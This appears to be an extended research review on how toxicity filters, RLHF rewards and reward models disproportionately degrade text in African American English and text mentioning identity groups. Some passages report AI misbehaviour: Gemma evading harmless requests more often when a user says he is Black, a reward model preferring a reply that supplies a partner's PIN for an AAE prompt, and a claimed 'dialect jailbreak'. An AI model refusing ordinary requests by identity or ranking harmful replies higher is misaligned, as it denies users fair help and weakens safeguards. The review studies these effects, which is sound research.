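Untreated GPT-2 had a perplexity 3.1 times as high on AAE as on WAE. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's exponent $\omega$ from 0 towards 5, that ratio rose to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5. They report that stronger settings widened the gap for the other methods too.

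The direction of this result is convincing, since the ratio rose at every step. The final figure exaggerates the difference, however, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token. The gap between the dialects in loss per token grew from 1.13 to 5.95, about fivefold, while the perplexity ratio grew 124-fold. GeDi's formula makes this kind of growth likely. The penalty on each token's log-probability is proportional to $\omega$, so even a small, constant bias in the guide produces a perplexity ratio that grows roughly exponentially with $\omega$.

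The average also doesn't show which words raise the perplexity. If the guide makes two or three words in a tweet very unlikely, those words alone can push up the perplexity of the whole tweet, even if the model predicts the rest as well as before. The n-word is a likely example. Groenwold and colleagues told the people rewriting the tweets to replace it but to keep swear words that are not specific to AAE, so the AAE versions contain a slur that the WAE versions lack. A guide trained on toxic comments would penalise that slur heavily. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the 384.5 comes from that word and how much from grammar like that of "She be telling people she eight."

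A ratio of 384.5 does not mean that GPT-2 became hundreds of times worse at talking to AAE speakers. At GeDi's default $\omega$ of 30, Xu and colleagues got nearly infinite perplexities, so they used 0.3 for the main comparison. Yet GeDi still produces readable text at its default strength, because generation requires only an acceptable next token, not the one that a particular person chose.

### What crowdworkers thought of the continuations

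To test whether readers noticed the damage, Xu and colleagues prompted each system with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets and had it write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each pair of continuations, one from untreated GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version. They chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant to the prompt, and which was closer to the prompt in style.

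All four methods reduced toxicity but also somewhat lowered quality. Crowdworkers found GeDi less relevant than untreated GPT-2 in more than 80% of judgements, and they rated every method except further training less fluent. The results were consistently worse on AAE prompts. Relevance fell the most, and crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation for relevance half as often on AAE prompts as on WAE ones.

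In one example, the WAE and AAE prompts both describe walking up to a man who is disrespecting a woman. The model with further training continued the WAE version with "but that he must not be", which is clumsy but on topic, and the AAE version with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s". GeDi's continuation of the AAE version was nonsense.

This test supports the claim about dialect better than the perplexity figures do. It compared each detoxified model with untreated GPT-2 on the same prompt, so GPT-2's considerable existing weakness in AAE cannot explain the difference. When Groenwold and colleagues compared untreated GPT-2's continuations of paired standard English and AAE prompts, crowdworkers judged the standard English continuation to be better in 54.5% of cases and the AAE one in 32.8%.

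However, the test used only 50 prompts per dialect, and the difference in slurs carries over to those prompts. The paper also does not report how many of the crowdworkers spoke AAE, and someone who doesn't understand a prompt cannot easily tell whether a continuation fits it.

The results also show why the harm went unnoticed. Krause and colleagues had found that GeDi reduced toxicity with no loss of linguistic quality, according to human ratings of 100 samples per model. But their prompts came from the same collection of comments they had used to train the guide, and they did not report results by dialect or group, so a method could do well on average in their test and still do badly on tweets in AAE.

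### Filtering the training text

The second study mainly examined a penalty applied to documents before training. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. They then trained three more models of the same design from scratch, each on a copy of C4 without the documents that scored above a set threshold on Perspective. The three thresholds were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

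These thresholds are very low. Moderators usually act on scores of 0.7 to 0.9. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, partly because its creators had already removed documents with words from a list of slurs and obscenities. So about 96% of the documents removed at the 0.2 threshold, and over 99% of those removed at 0.05, had scores below 0.5, meaning they were more likely harmless than toxic by Perspective's own estimate.

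The table shows how this affected the models. "Clean" documents scored below 0.1 and "toxic" ones 0.5 or more. The last column gives results for nontoxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Threshold | Documents kept | Loss on clean documents | Loss on toxic documents | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
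| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 0.17 |

The two milder filters worked as intended, making toxic text much harder to predict while leaving clean text nearly unaffected. Moving to the strictest filter was not worthwhile, because it reduced the probability of toxicity only from 0.20 to 0.17 and raised the loss on clean documents by 0.15. The strictest model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

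To see whether filtering worsened predictions more for some groups than others, Welbl and colleagues computed loss gaps on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. Wikipedia suits this test because its sentences are written in one formal register and are rarely toxic. Before filtering, the model predicted text about men and women about equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414). Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women.

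The unfiltered model did better on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about any other ethnic group, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Yet filtering hurt performance most on text about Hispanic Americans and least on text about European Americans. A filter can therefore create a new disadvantage, so developers cannot predict which groups it will affect by looking at where the unfiltered model is weakest.

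The dialect test used 10,000 tweets that a statistical model had classed as AAE or WAE. In its summary of the work, DeepMind (2021) describes a loss gap that grew with stricter filtering in both dialects and was consistently larger for AAE. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. If it treats web documents the same way, the filters removed a larger share of AAE documents than of WAE documents, and AAE was already rare in C4, with roughly 255,000 documents.

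### Why "gay" dominated the remaining flags

Of the strictest model's texts that still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. The share containing "Muslim" also rose, from 3.9% to 11.7%.

These percentages are shares of the flagged texts only, so they don't show whether filtering made the model mention gay people more or less often. If the number of flagged texts containing "gay" had stayed the same while the other flagged texts fell by about 90%, the share would still have risen from 4.1% to 30.2%. The word appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's output, but Welbl and colleagues give no such figure for the filtered model.

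It does show that as a model becomes less toxic, the classifier's mistakes make up more of what it flags. After strong detoxification, human annotators judged most of the texts that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Not all of the errors involved identity terms, and one of the paper's examples is a beer review that scored 0.90. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts that did mention identity terms and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

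A developer who keeps optimising against the same classifier at this stage is increasingly training the model to avoid words like "gay".

### Evidence on the other side

Two of the DeepMind study's results are more reassuring. First, Perspective scored continuations of AAE prompts as more toxic than continuations of WAE prompts, both before filtering (a probability of 0.72 against 0.59) and after the strictest filtering (0.22 against 0.14), but human raters did not see this difference. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, their average ratings for the unfiltered model were 0.11 for AAE prompts and 0.10 for WAE prompts. For the filtered model, they were 0.02 and 0.04.

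With only 100 samples in each condition and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, these ratings are too imprecise to reveal a small difference. But they suggest that much of the gap in the automatic scores came from Perspective's bias rather than the model's behaviour. They also show that filtering reduced toxicity for people who write in AAE, a benefit to weigh against the loss gap. They don't contradict the loss gap, because a polite reply can still fail to address what the person meant.

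Text quality barely changed, which is also reassuring. Raters found 98% of the unfiltered model's texts comprehensible, 98% grammatical and 92% consistent with the prompt, compared with 97%, 98% and 90% for the strictest model. This seems to conflict with the first study, in which crowdworkers noticed a clear decline.

The two tests differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Welbl and colleagues used ordinary web sentences as prompts and did not report quality by dialect, so a decline limited to AAE would barely have shown up in their results. Their raters judged each text separately, and scores near 98% left little room to distinguish good texts from better ones, whereas Xu's crowdworkers had to choose the better text. The methods also differed. Even where both teams used PPLM, Welbl's team removed highly repetitive texts before the raters saw them. Training on filtered text seems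 to reduce quality only slightly on ordinary prompts. Only Xu's study tested AAE prompts, and it used other methods, so neither study shows whether the same is true for AAE.

### Why a small loss gap proves little

Welbl and colleagues also tested output filtering, which produced better toxicity scores than filtering the training data. Applied to the untreated model, it reduced the probability of toxicity on nontoxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05. The loss gaps were small and similar for every group, at most 0.09 to 0.13. But the bound mentioned earlier keeps the loss gap small no matter how biased the filter is, so these results don't show that the method has no side effects.

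Take a filter that draws a text $x$ from a model, accepts it with probability $c(x)$, and otherwise draws again until it accepts one. Harmless-looking texts always pass, and flagged texts pass with probability $\varepsilon$. If the model produces $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the filtered system produces it with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p(x')\,c(x').$$

$Z$ is the average chance of acceptance, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot make $q(x)$ smaller. Since $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, it follows that $q(x) \ge \varepsilon\, p(x)$. Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens $n$ turns this into a statement about loss per token:

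$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln q(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) \;-\; \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

The last term is the most that filtering can add. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ it is $4.605/100$, which is the 0.046 given earlier.

If 2% of a model's texts mention gay men and such a filter flags them all, these mentions fall to about one text in 4,900. The loss barely changes, because the filter makes one decision per text and the loss averages the effect over every token. Even a filter that lets through only one flagged text in 100 million adds at most 0.18 to the loss, about the same as the strictest training filter added on clean documents. The bound is higher for short texts, reaching 0.23 for a 20-token tweet with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so this kind of bias is easier to detect in them.

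The same reasoning applies to the first study, in which Xu and colleagues reported no perplexity for their output filter, reasoning that filtering after generation leaves the model's perplexity unchanged. But the filter does change the perplexity of the system as a whole. It returned the lowest-scoring of ten continuations. Suppose the classifier scores a harmless continuation as more toxic than 90% of what the model would write. The filter returns it only if the other nine all score even worse, which has a probability of $0.1^9$. Since the continuation could appear in any of the ten positions, the filter reduces its frequency by a factor of 100 million.

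Welbl and colleagues argue that the warning also applies to filtered training data. If a model perfectly reproduced its training text, filtering its output and training a new model on what remained would be equivalent to training on a filtered version of the original text. If the new model also learned perfectly, it would have the same small loss gaps and hidden biases as the output filter. Real models don't learn perfectly, so the equivalence is only approximate, but it is enough to show that a small loss gap does not rule out hidden biases.

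### Other explanations for the gaps

A large loss gap is better evidence than a small one, but it can have more than one cause. In the first study, the main alternative explanation is that the methods were trained on comments and tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the rise in perplexity.

The study's figures suggest that general damage to the model explains a lot of the effect for some methods. Further training on nontoxic comments raised the loss by 1.15 on toxic WAE tweets and by 0.92 on harmless ones, so about four fifths of the apparent "forgetting of toxicity" also occurred on harmless text. For PPLM the proportion was over nine tenths. If AAE tweets differ more from news comments than WAE tweets do, general damage could raise the loss more on AAE tweets even if the toxicity labels were unbiased. The study had no control model trained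 further on a random mix of toxic and nontoxic comments, which would have separated the two explanations.

The shift is a less convincing explanation for the identity terms. People often discuss Muslims, Mexicans and gay rights in comments on the news, so a model shifted towards such comments should not give those words much lower probability. GeDi's results also point to the labels. Its guide compares toxic comments with nontoxic ones, which according to Krause and colleagues cancels out what the two share, including the style of comments. GeDi caused the least damage to harmless WAE, as one would expect if the style cancels out, but it still tripled the perplexity of tweets with identity terms.

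The second study largely avoids this problem. Its filtered and unfiltered models both learned from web documents, so tweets were equally unfamiliar to both. Its weak point is that the most strictly filtered model was trained on only 22% of the documents. A model trained on less varied text may lose rare dialects and topics first, even if the documents were removed for reasons unrelated to toxicity. A model trained on a random 22% of C4 would have tested this. The gap between the dialects already appeared at the 0.2 threshold, where 85% of the documents remained, so lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The tweets were also not paired, so the AAE and WAE sets may differ in subject as well as dialect.

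The two experiments have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The shift from comments cannot explain the DeepMind gaps, and differences in subject cannot explain why continuations got worse on paired prompts. It is reasonable to conclude that these methods disproportionately harmed text about some groups and, to a lesser extent, text in AAE.

The cause of the gaps is less certain. Both teams blame biased classifiers and labels, and the audits of moderation systems make that plausible. Xu and colleagues add that several very different methods had the same problem, which suggests the problem came from the data those methods shared. But neither team repeated its experiment with a less biased classifier to see whether the gaps shrank.

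### What newer models add

Measuring dialect gaps in current models cannot settle the matter, because those gaps have many sources, and a toxicity penalty would be only one of them. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found differences at every stage, from how software splits text into tokens to how finished models respond. In pre-training, the same text in two dialects pushed a model's parameters in more different directions than two unrelated texts in standard English did. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training, scored isolated AAE words higher than standard English ones. When they scored whole passages of reasoning, they penalised AAE by an amount that varied with the task and the model.

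The perplexity test has improved since 2021. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measures how well a model predicts an AAE and a standard English continuation after a context in each dialect. A model that treats the dialects alike should assign a higher probability to the matching continuation in both cases. This comparison detects when a model can interpret AAE but predicts that the next sentence will be in standard English. A single perplexity score would not show this.

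One result appears to point the other way. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards. The uncensored version's explanations in response to AAE questions scored 11% higher on a standard measure of reading ease. The researchers had already found that models simplify their explanations for AAE speakers, so they concluded that safeguards may reduce this bias. However, they compared the two versions only on AAE questions, and the uncensored version may write more simply for everyone. The 2021 experiments also did not measure reading ease, and safeguards include much besides toxicity penalties, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

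## Rewarding a model sentence by sentence

Many developers adjust a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and repeat this for many prompts. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, then learns to give the chosen responses higher scores. Finally, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

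A model trained only to score well could drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so the objective also penalises moving away from the original model. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The KL divergence measures how much their probabilities differ, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two models closer.

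A single score for a long response doesn't show which part earned it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewarding smaller units works better. One of their experiments applied a toxicity penalty to individual sentences.

### The detoxification experiment

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using Perspective as the reward model instead of collecting new human feedback. In one version, the whole response received a reward of 1 minus its Perspective score. In the other, Perspective scored the text again after every sentence, and the sentence received a penalty equal to any rise in the score or a reward equal to any fall.

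| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the highest Perspective score among four continuations of up to 48 tokens, averaged over prompts. Earlier figures for GPT-2 used 25 continuations, so they are not comparable. DExperts, like GeDi, steers the model during generation. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency, is computed on the generated text using the larger GPT-2 XL.

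The sentence reward produced the least toxic text and left perplexity almost unchanged. Toxicity also fell faster during training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the reward showing where the toxic content is.

The comparison is slightly uneven because, after a search over settings, the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.3 for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for the sentence reward. A higher $\beta$ gave lower perplexity and higher toxicity, so part of the sentence reward's advantage on toxicity may come from its weaker KL penalty. But a weaker penalty would probably have worsened the whole-response model's perplexity, which was already the higher of the two, so the sentence reward still seems to offer a better trade-off.

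Wu and colleagues did not measure effects on groups or dialects. Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity score, so its errors could not show up in the results.

The perplexity figure would not reveal collateral suppression either, because it covers only text the model generated and does not measure how well the model predicts harmless text written by people. The figure might even improve if the model avoided AAE, which GPT-2 models predict poorly.

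### Why the target stays the same

Suppose a response has three sentences and Perspective's running scores are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.42 (invented numbers). With a starting score of zero, the sentence rewards are -0.05, -0.35 and -0.02, which add up to -0.42. The whole-response reward is 1 - 0.42 = 0.58, which is 1 higher than that sum.

This works for any response. Let $c_j$ be the score of the first $j$ sentences, and $c_0$ the score before the first one. The rewards for $L$ sentences telescope, meaning that the intermediate scores cancel:

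$$(c_0-c_1)+(c_1-c_2)+\dots+(c_{L-1}-c_L) \;=\; c_0-c_L$$

The whole-response reward is $1-c_L$, so it always differs from the sum of the sentence rewards by $1-c_0$. The intermediate scores don't affect that sum. If $c_0$ were 0 and the running scores were 0.40, 0.05 and 0.42, the second sentence would earn a reward of 0.35 for diluting the first, but the sum would still be -0.42.

A constant difference cannot change which model is best. For the objective above, the best possible model has a known form:

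$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding a constant to $R$ multiplies the weight of every response by the same number, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels that number. The sentence reward and the whole-response reward therefore have the same ideal outcome at the same $\beta$.

This is a case of potential-based reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ at each step doesn't change which policies are optimal. Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step, $\Phi$, the potential, is an estimate of how good a situation is, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. In the detoxification experiment, the potential is the negative of the Perspective score of the text so far.

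The theorem holds even if the potential is wrong, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Bad hints may therefore slow learning, but they cannot change its goal. This does not protect against the classifier's errors here, because both the hints and the final reward come from it. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of a harmless sentence, both kinds of reward favour a model that avoids it. The sentence reward also penalises that sentence directly, so the model would probably learn to avoid it sooner.

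The formula also shows how strong the avoidance could become. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two harmless responses, and Perspective scores one of them 0.4 higher because it mentions gay men. The ideal model writes that response 3.8 times less often than the other at $\beta = 0.3$, and 55 times less often at $\beta = 0.1$. The sentence-level model in the experiment had the lower $\beta$, so its ideal outcome contained more of Perspective's bias, regardless of the size of the penalised unit.

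### Discounting and other limits of the argument

The sum telescopes only if rewards count equally whenever they arrive. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. The sentence reward in the experiment has no matching correction, so with $\gamma$ below 1 the intermediate scores would no longer cancel, and late toxicity would incur a smaller penalty than early toxicity. With a discount of 0.95 per sentence, for example, the penalties above would add up to 0.401. If the whole rise to 0.42 came in the third sentence, the penalty would be only 0.379.

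The cancellation is exact if Wu and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, but they give no value for $\gamma$. They do report a "discounting factor" of 0.99 for the whole-response reward and 0.95 for the sentence reward, but they label it $\lambda$. In PPO, their training algorithm, $\lambda$ controls how the software estimates each token's contribution to the reward and does not change the objective. The documentation for Swift, a toolkit for training language models, lists the two settings separately, with defaults of 1.0 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda$.

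The value of $\lambda$ does affect learning. With $\gamma = 1$, a reward on the 48th token enters the estimate for the first token with a weight of $\lambda^{47}$, which is 0.62 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and 0.09 at $\lambda = 0.95$. A second network, which predicts future rewards, supplies the rest. Sentence rewards arrive closer to the words that caused them, so less depends on that prediction, which may be why they work faster.

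The argument also applies only to the ideal end point, which real training rarely reaches. The experiment stopped after 200,000 sampled responses, and the two models could have developed different side effects by then.

Some of those differences could favour the sentence reward. If a response mentions gay men harmlessly and then insults someone, a whole-response penalty initially makes both sentences less likely, and the model needs many more samples to learn that only the insult caused the penalty. A sentence reward can distinguish the two sentences immediately if Perspective scores the harmless one correctly. The experiment did not test whether this happens.

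### Token rewards that do not cancel

*TLCR* (2024) narrows the reward further by giving every token its own, using labels from GPT-4. The researchers showed GPT-4 a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and asked it to improve the rejected one with as few edits as possible. Tokens GPT-4 removed or replaced counted as negative, tokens it put in counted as positive, and the rest were neutral. A smaller model, Llama 2 7B, then learned to estimate the probability $D$ that a token is positive, given the words before it. The token's reward is $2D-1$, which runs from -1 to 1.

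These rewards need not add up to an existing score for the whole response. If each token gets a reward of 0.2, a 50-token response gets 10 in total and a 100-token response gets 20. The token rewards therefore define a new target, which may be better or worse than the old one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that rewards without the potential-based form are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and that repeated bonuses can favour longer outputs.

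In *TLCR*, a model trained without negative rewards wrote longer responses, which collected more positive rewards, and a model trained without positive rewards wrote shorter ones, which avoided penalties. The full method worked well by general measures, scoring 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench (80 questions, with answers graded by GPT-4), compared with 4.68 for a whole-response reward. *TLCR* does not report effects on groups or dialects.

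If GPT-4 deletes an insult and leaves "gay" in place, the token model can learn to penalise the insult but not "gay". However, GPT-4's edits can also teach the token model to prefer standard forms. In one example from the paper, the token model marked "samoosa" as unfavourable in a correct description of the snack. The researchers attributed this to an apparent spelling error, but "samoosa" is a normal spelling in South African English. An editor with a similar preference might replace the "be" in "She be telling people she eight", and the token model would then learn to penalise correct AAE grammar.

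Token rewards can also preserve the original training target. *RED* (2024) derives them from an existing whole-response reward model and treats them as potential-based shaping. If that holds, the method should keep the original reward model's biases, just as the sentence reward keeps Perspective's. Whether rewards create a new target depends on whether they are changes in a single running score, and only some token rewards are. Methods that alter the training loss on individual tokens during pretraining have no reward model.

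### Do reward models score AAE lower?

Most RLHF uses a learned reward model instead of Perspective, so any bias in that model can reach the finished assistant. For *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They compared the originals, mostly in WAE, with machine translations into AAE.

All 17 models picked the better response less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal. When the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model preferred a reply that supplied a PIN. Errors like this would make an assistant less safe as well as less helpful for AAE speakers.

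The models also scored the translated responses lower, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model scored replies in WAE higher.

These results look much weaker when people wrote the AAE. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored the WAE version significantly higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no significant difference. However, these texts were mostly tweets and had no prompts, unlike the material the models usually score. The translations used rules for grammar and for spelling that imitates pronunciation, and AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the naturalness of the respelled texts at only 3.01 out of 5. Some of the penalty may therefore be for strange spelling, such as "uploat" for "upload" in one translated reply.

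Newer work also finds that reward models don't consistently give higher scores with one dialect than the other. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer after a question in standard English and after the same question in AAE. On average, the models scored the answer higher after standard English for algorithm problems (by 0.43 points), but higher after AAE for logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). The difference for mathematics was not significant, and all the effects were small relative to the spread of scores. People rewrote the questions in AAE, as in the part of the earlier study with mixed results. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on AAE is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower, although the accuracy result depends on machine translation.

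The main evidence on identity terms comes from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten reward models to score 7,350 answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and compared the rankings with votes from a website where people choose between pairs of the same items. "Black people" ranked around 200th in the votes but about 6,591st on average across the models. The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may have taught the models to give such terms low scores, because the terms appear in both respectful and abusive text.

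That would be collateral suppression, but the study did not test the cause. Its voters were also not a representative sample. A bare phrase offered as "the greatest thing ever" is unusual input, so the result doesn't show how the models would score an ordinary sentence such as "I am a gay man."

### How assistants respond to dialect and identity

None of the tests below compared the same assistant with and without a toxicity penalty, so they cannot show whether such a penalty caused any worse answers.

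In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no identity but phrased the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singaporean English.

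Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for the user who claimed to be Black than for the one who claimed to be white. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Even so, the two conditions differed only in the word for the user's race, so this is good evidence that an identity term can worsen an answer to a harmless request, though only for one model and one way of stating an identity.

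The researchers' figures for AAE don't support the "dialect jailbreak" they describe, in which dialect makes the model less likely to refuse. Gemma evaded 630 requests when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 when the instruction was in standard English and the user gave no identity. The fall from 630 to 116 therefore seems to come from leaving out the user's identity, not from adding AAE. The AAE condition also used only one instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so it is weak evidence of how the model treats AAE in general.

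Yang tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, including GPT-5.5, on reasoning problems in mathematics, logic, algorithms and planning. Every family did worse when the problems were in AAE. In a related test of nine small open models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The unfamiliar look of the text therefore can't fully explain the gap.

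Models still favour standard English when they continue a user's text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, all six open models tested, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to the original AAE one, even after an AAE opening. Part of this preference may arise because Google's Gemini wrote the standard English versions, and language models often predict machine-written text more easily. The preference was strongest for sentence-level grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody", so it does not depend on slurs or profanity. It was weaker for habitual "be", as in "She be telling people she eight".

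## Which words get blamed when toxicity is marked inside a text

A penalty on single tokens needs labels that mark the toxic ones. *TLCR* derived its labels from GPT-4's edits. Developers can also ask people to highlight the toxic words, work out which words raised a text-level classifier's score, or count which words are more common in toxic text than in other text. (Influence scores, which trace a model's toxic output back to its training tokens, come up later.)

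We can compare these methods on the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" and an invented abusive one, "Shut up, you stupid gay man." A good method would flag "stupid" in the abusive sentence and nothing in the harmless one. Whether "gay" is part of the insult is debatable, and the methods treat the word differently.

### Highlighting by people

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Three crowdworkers, from a pool of 253 chosen after a trial with 621, labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most called it hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post had 23.

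Normal posts got no highlights, so "I am a gay man" would be safe if the annotators labelled it correctly. It is less clear whether the identity term in the abusive sentence would be safe, because hate speech targets a group and the group's name is part of the reason for calling a post hateful. The three most common content words in the hateful highlights were the n-word, an anti-Jewish slur and "moslems". In the offensive highlights, "white" was the third most common.

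The annotators often disagreed. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts for which a new classifier's prediction differed from the HateXplain label. They found problems with 335 of them, or 17% of the whole test set, including posts labelled "normal" that contained derogatory language about a group.

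Mathew and colleagues also used the highlights to train classifiers. Their networks give each word a weight, known as attention, and the training penalised weights that differed from the highlights. For normal posts, the target was an equal weight for every word. One of their bias measures, like that of Yee and colleagues, was how often a toxic post that didn't mention a group scored higher than a harmless one that did. Combined over ten groups, this measure improved from 0.709 to 0.745 for BERT, a Google language model often adapted for classification. For a smaller network it worsened from 0.662 to 0.636, although the paper's text reports an improvement on every bias measure. Two other bias measures improved for both models.

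The researchers credit the improvement to the group names in the highlights but did not test this. The equal weights for normal posts could also explain it, since they discourage a classifier from fixing on a word like "gay". Either way, the benefit may not carry over to a token penalty. If a developer penalises the highlighted words directly, every highlighted group name becomes a word to avoid.

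For the Toxic Spans task, a 2021 competition, the organisers took 10,629 comments that most annotators had already judged toxic and asked up to seven people per comment which parts made it toxic (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021, *SemEval-2021 Task 5*). A character counted as toxic if most of that comment's annotators had highlighted it. Most highlights were single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" were among the most common. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.61 on 35 comments and above 0.55 on larger samples.

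Suppose all seven annotators highlight "stupid" in the abusive sentence and three extend the highlight to "stupid gay man". The majority rule flags only "stupid". If a fourth annotator extends the highlight, the rule flags "gay" as toxic too.

The best of the 91 teams achieved an F1 score of 70.8 out of 100, and the median was 67.6. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged text that the annotators had also highlighted, with recall, the share of the annotators' highlights that the system found. But *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) notes that the dataset has no harmless comments. The scores therefore don't show how often a system would flag "gay" in "I am a gay man".

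Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021) looked for this kind of error in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* by swapping "black" and "white" in a comment about slavery. Their system flagged "black" in both versions and "white" in neither. It also flagged "immigrants" after "Mexican" but not after "American". This is a single example, not a measured rate, but it shows that the system had learned to flag some group names and not others.

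Language models can also highlight toxic words, though the published results are mediocre. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, had students mark the toxic words in 5,506 texts. "Black" was among the 25 words they marked most often. A small model trained on these highlights reached an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were given only instructions. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.79 but a precision of 0.55, so it flagged many words that the students had not. Newer models may do better, but agreement among the students was only 0.55, so there is no clear standard to match. Most of this work is in English, though *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds human highlights for Hindi and Telugu.

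### Working backwards from a classifier

Attribution needs only a classifier trained on whole texts. In its simplest form, software removes a word, records how far the toxicity score falls, and blames the word for the difference. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used a more careful version. The blame for a word $w$ in a text $x$ is

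$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big],$$

where $s$ is the classifier's raw score and $x \setminus w$ is the text with $w$ masked. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. This separates the effect of the word itself from the effect of its combination with those neighbours.

To illustrate the simple form with invented scores, suppose the classifier scores the abusive sentence at 3.0, which falls to 1.2 without "stupid" and to 1.4 without "gay". The blame is therefore 1.8 for "stupid" and 1.6 for "gay". The classifier scores "I am a gay man" at 0.9, which falls to -1.1 without "gay", so "gay" gets a blame of 2.0. Attribution correctly traces this last sentence's score to "gay", but the classifier should have scored the sentence lower.

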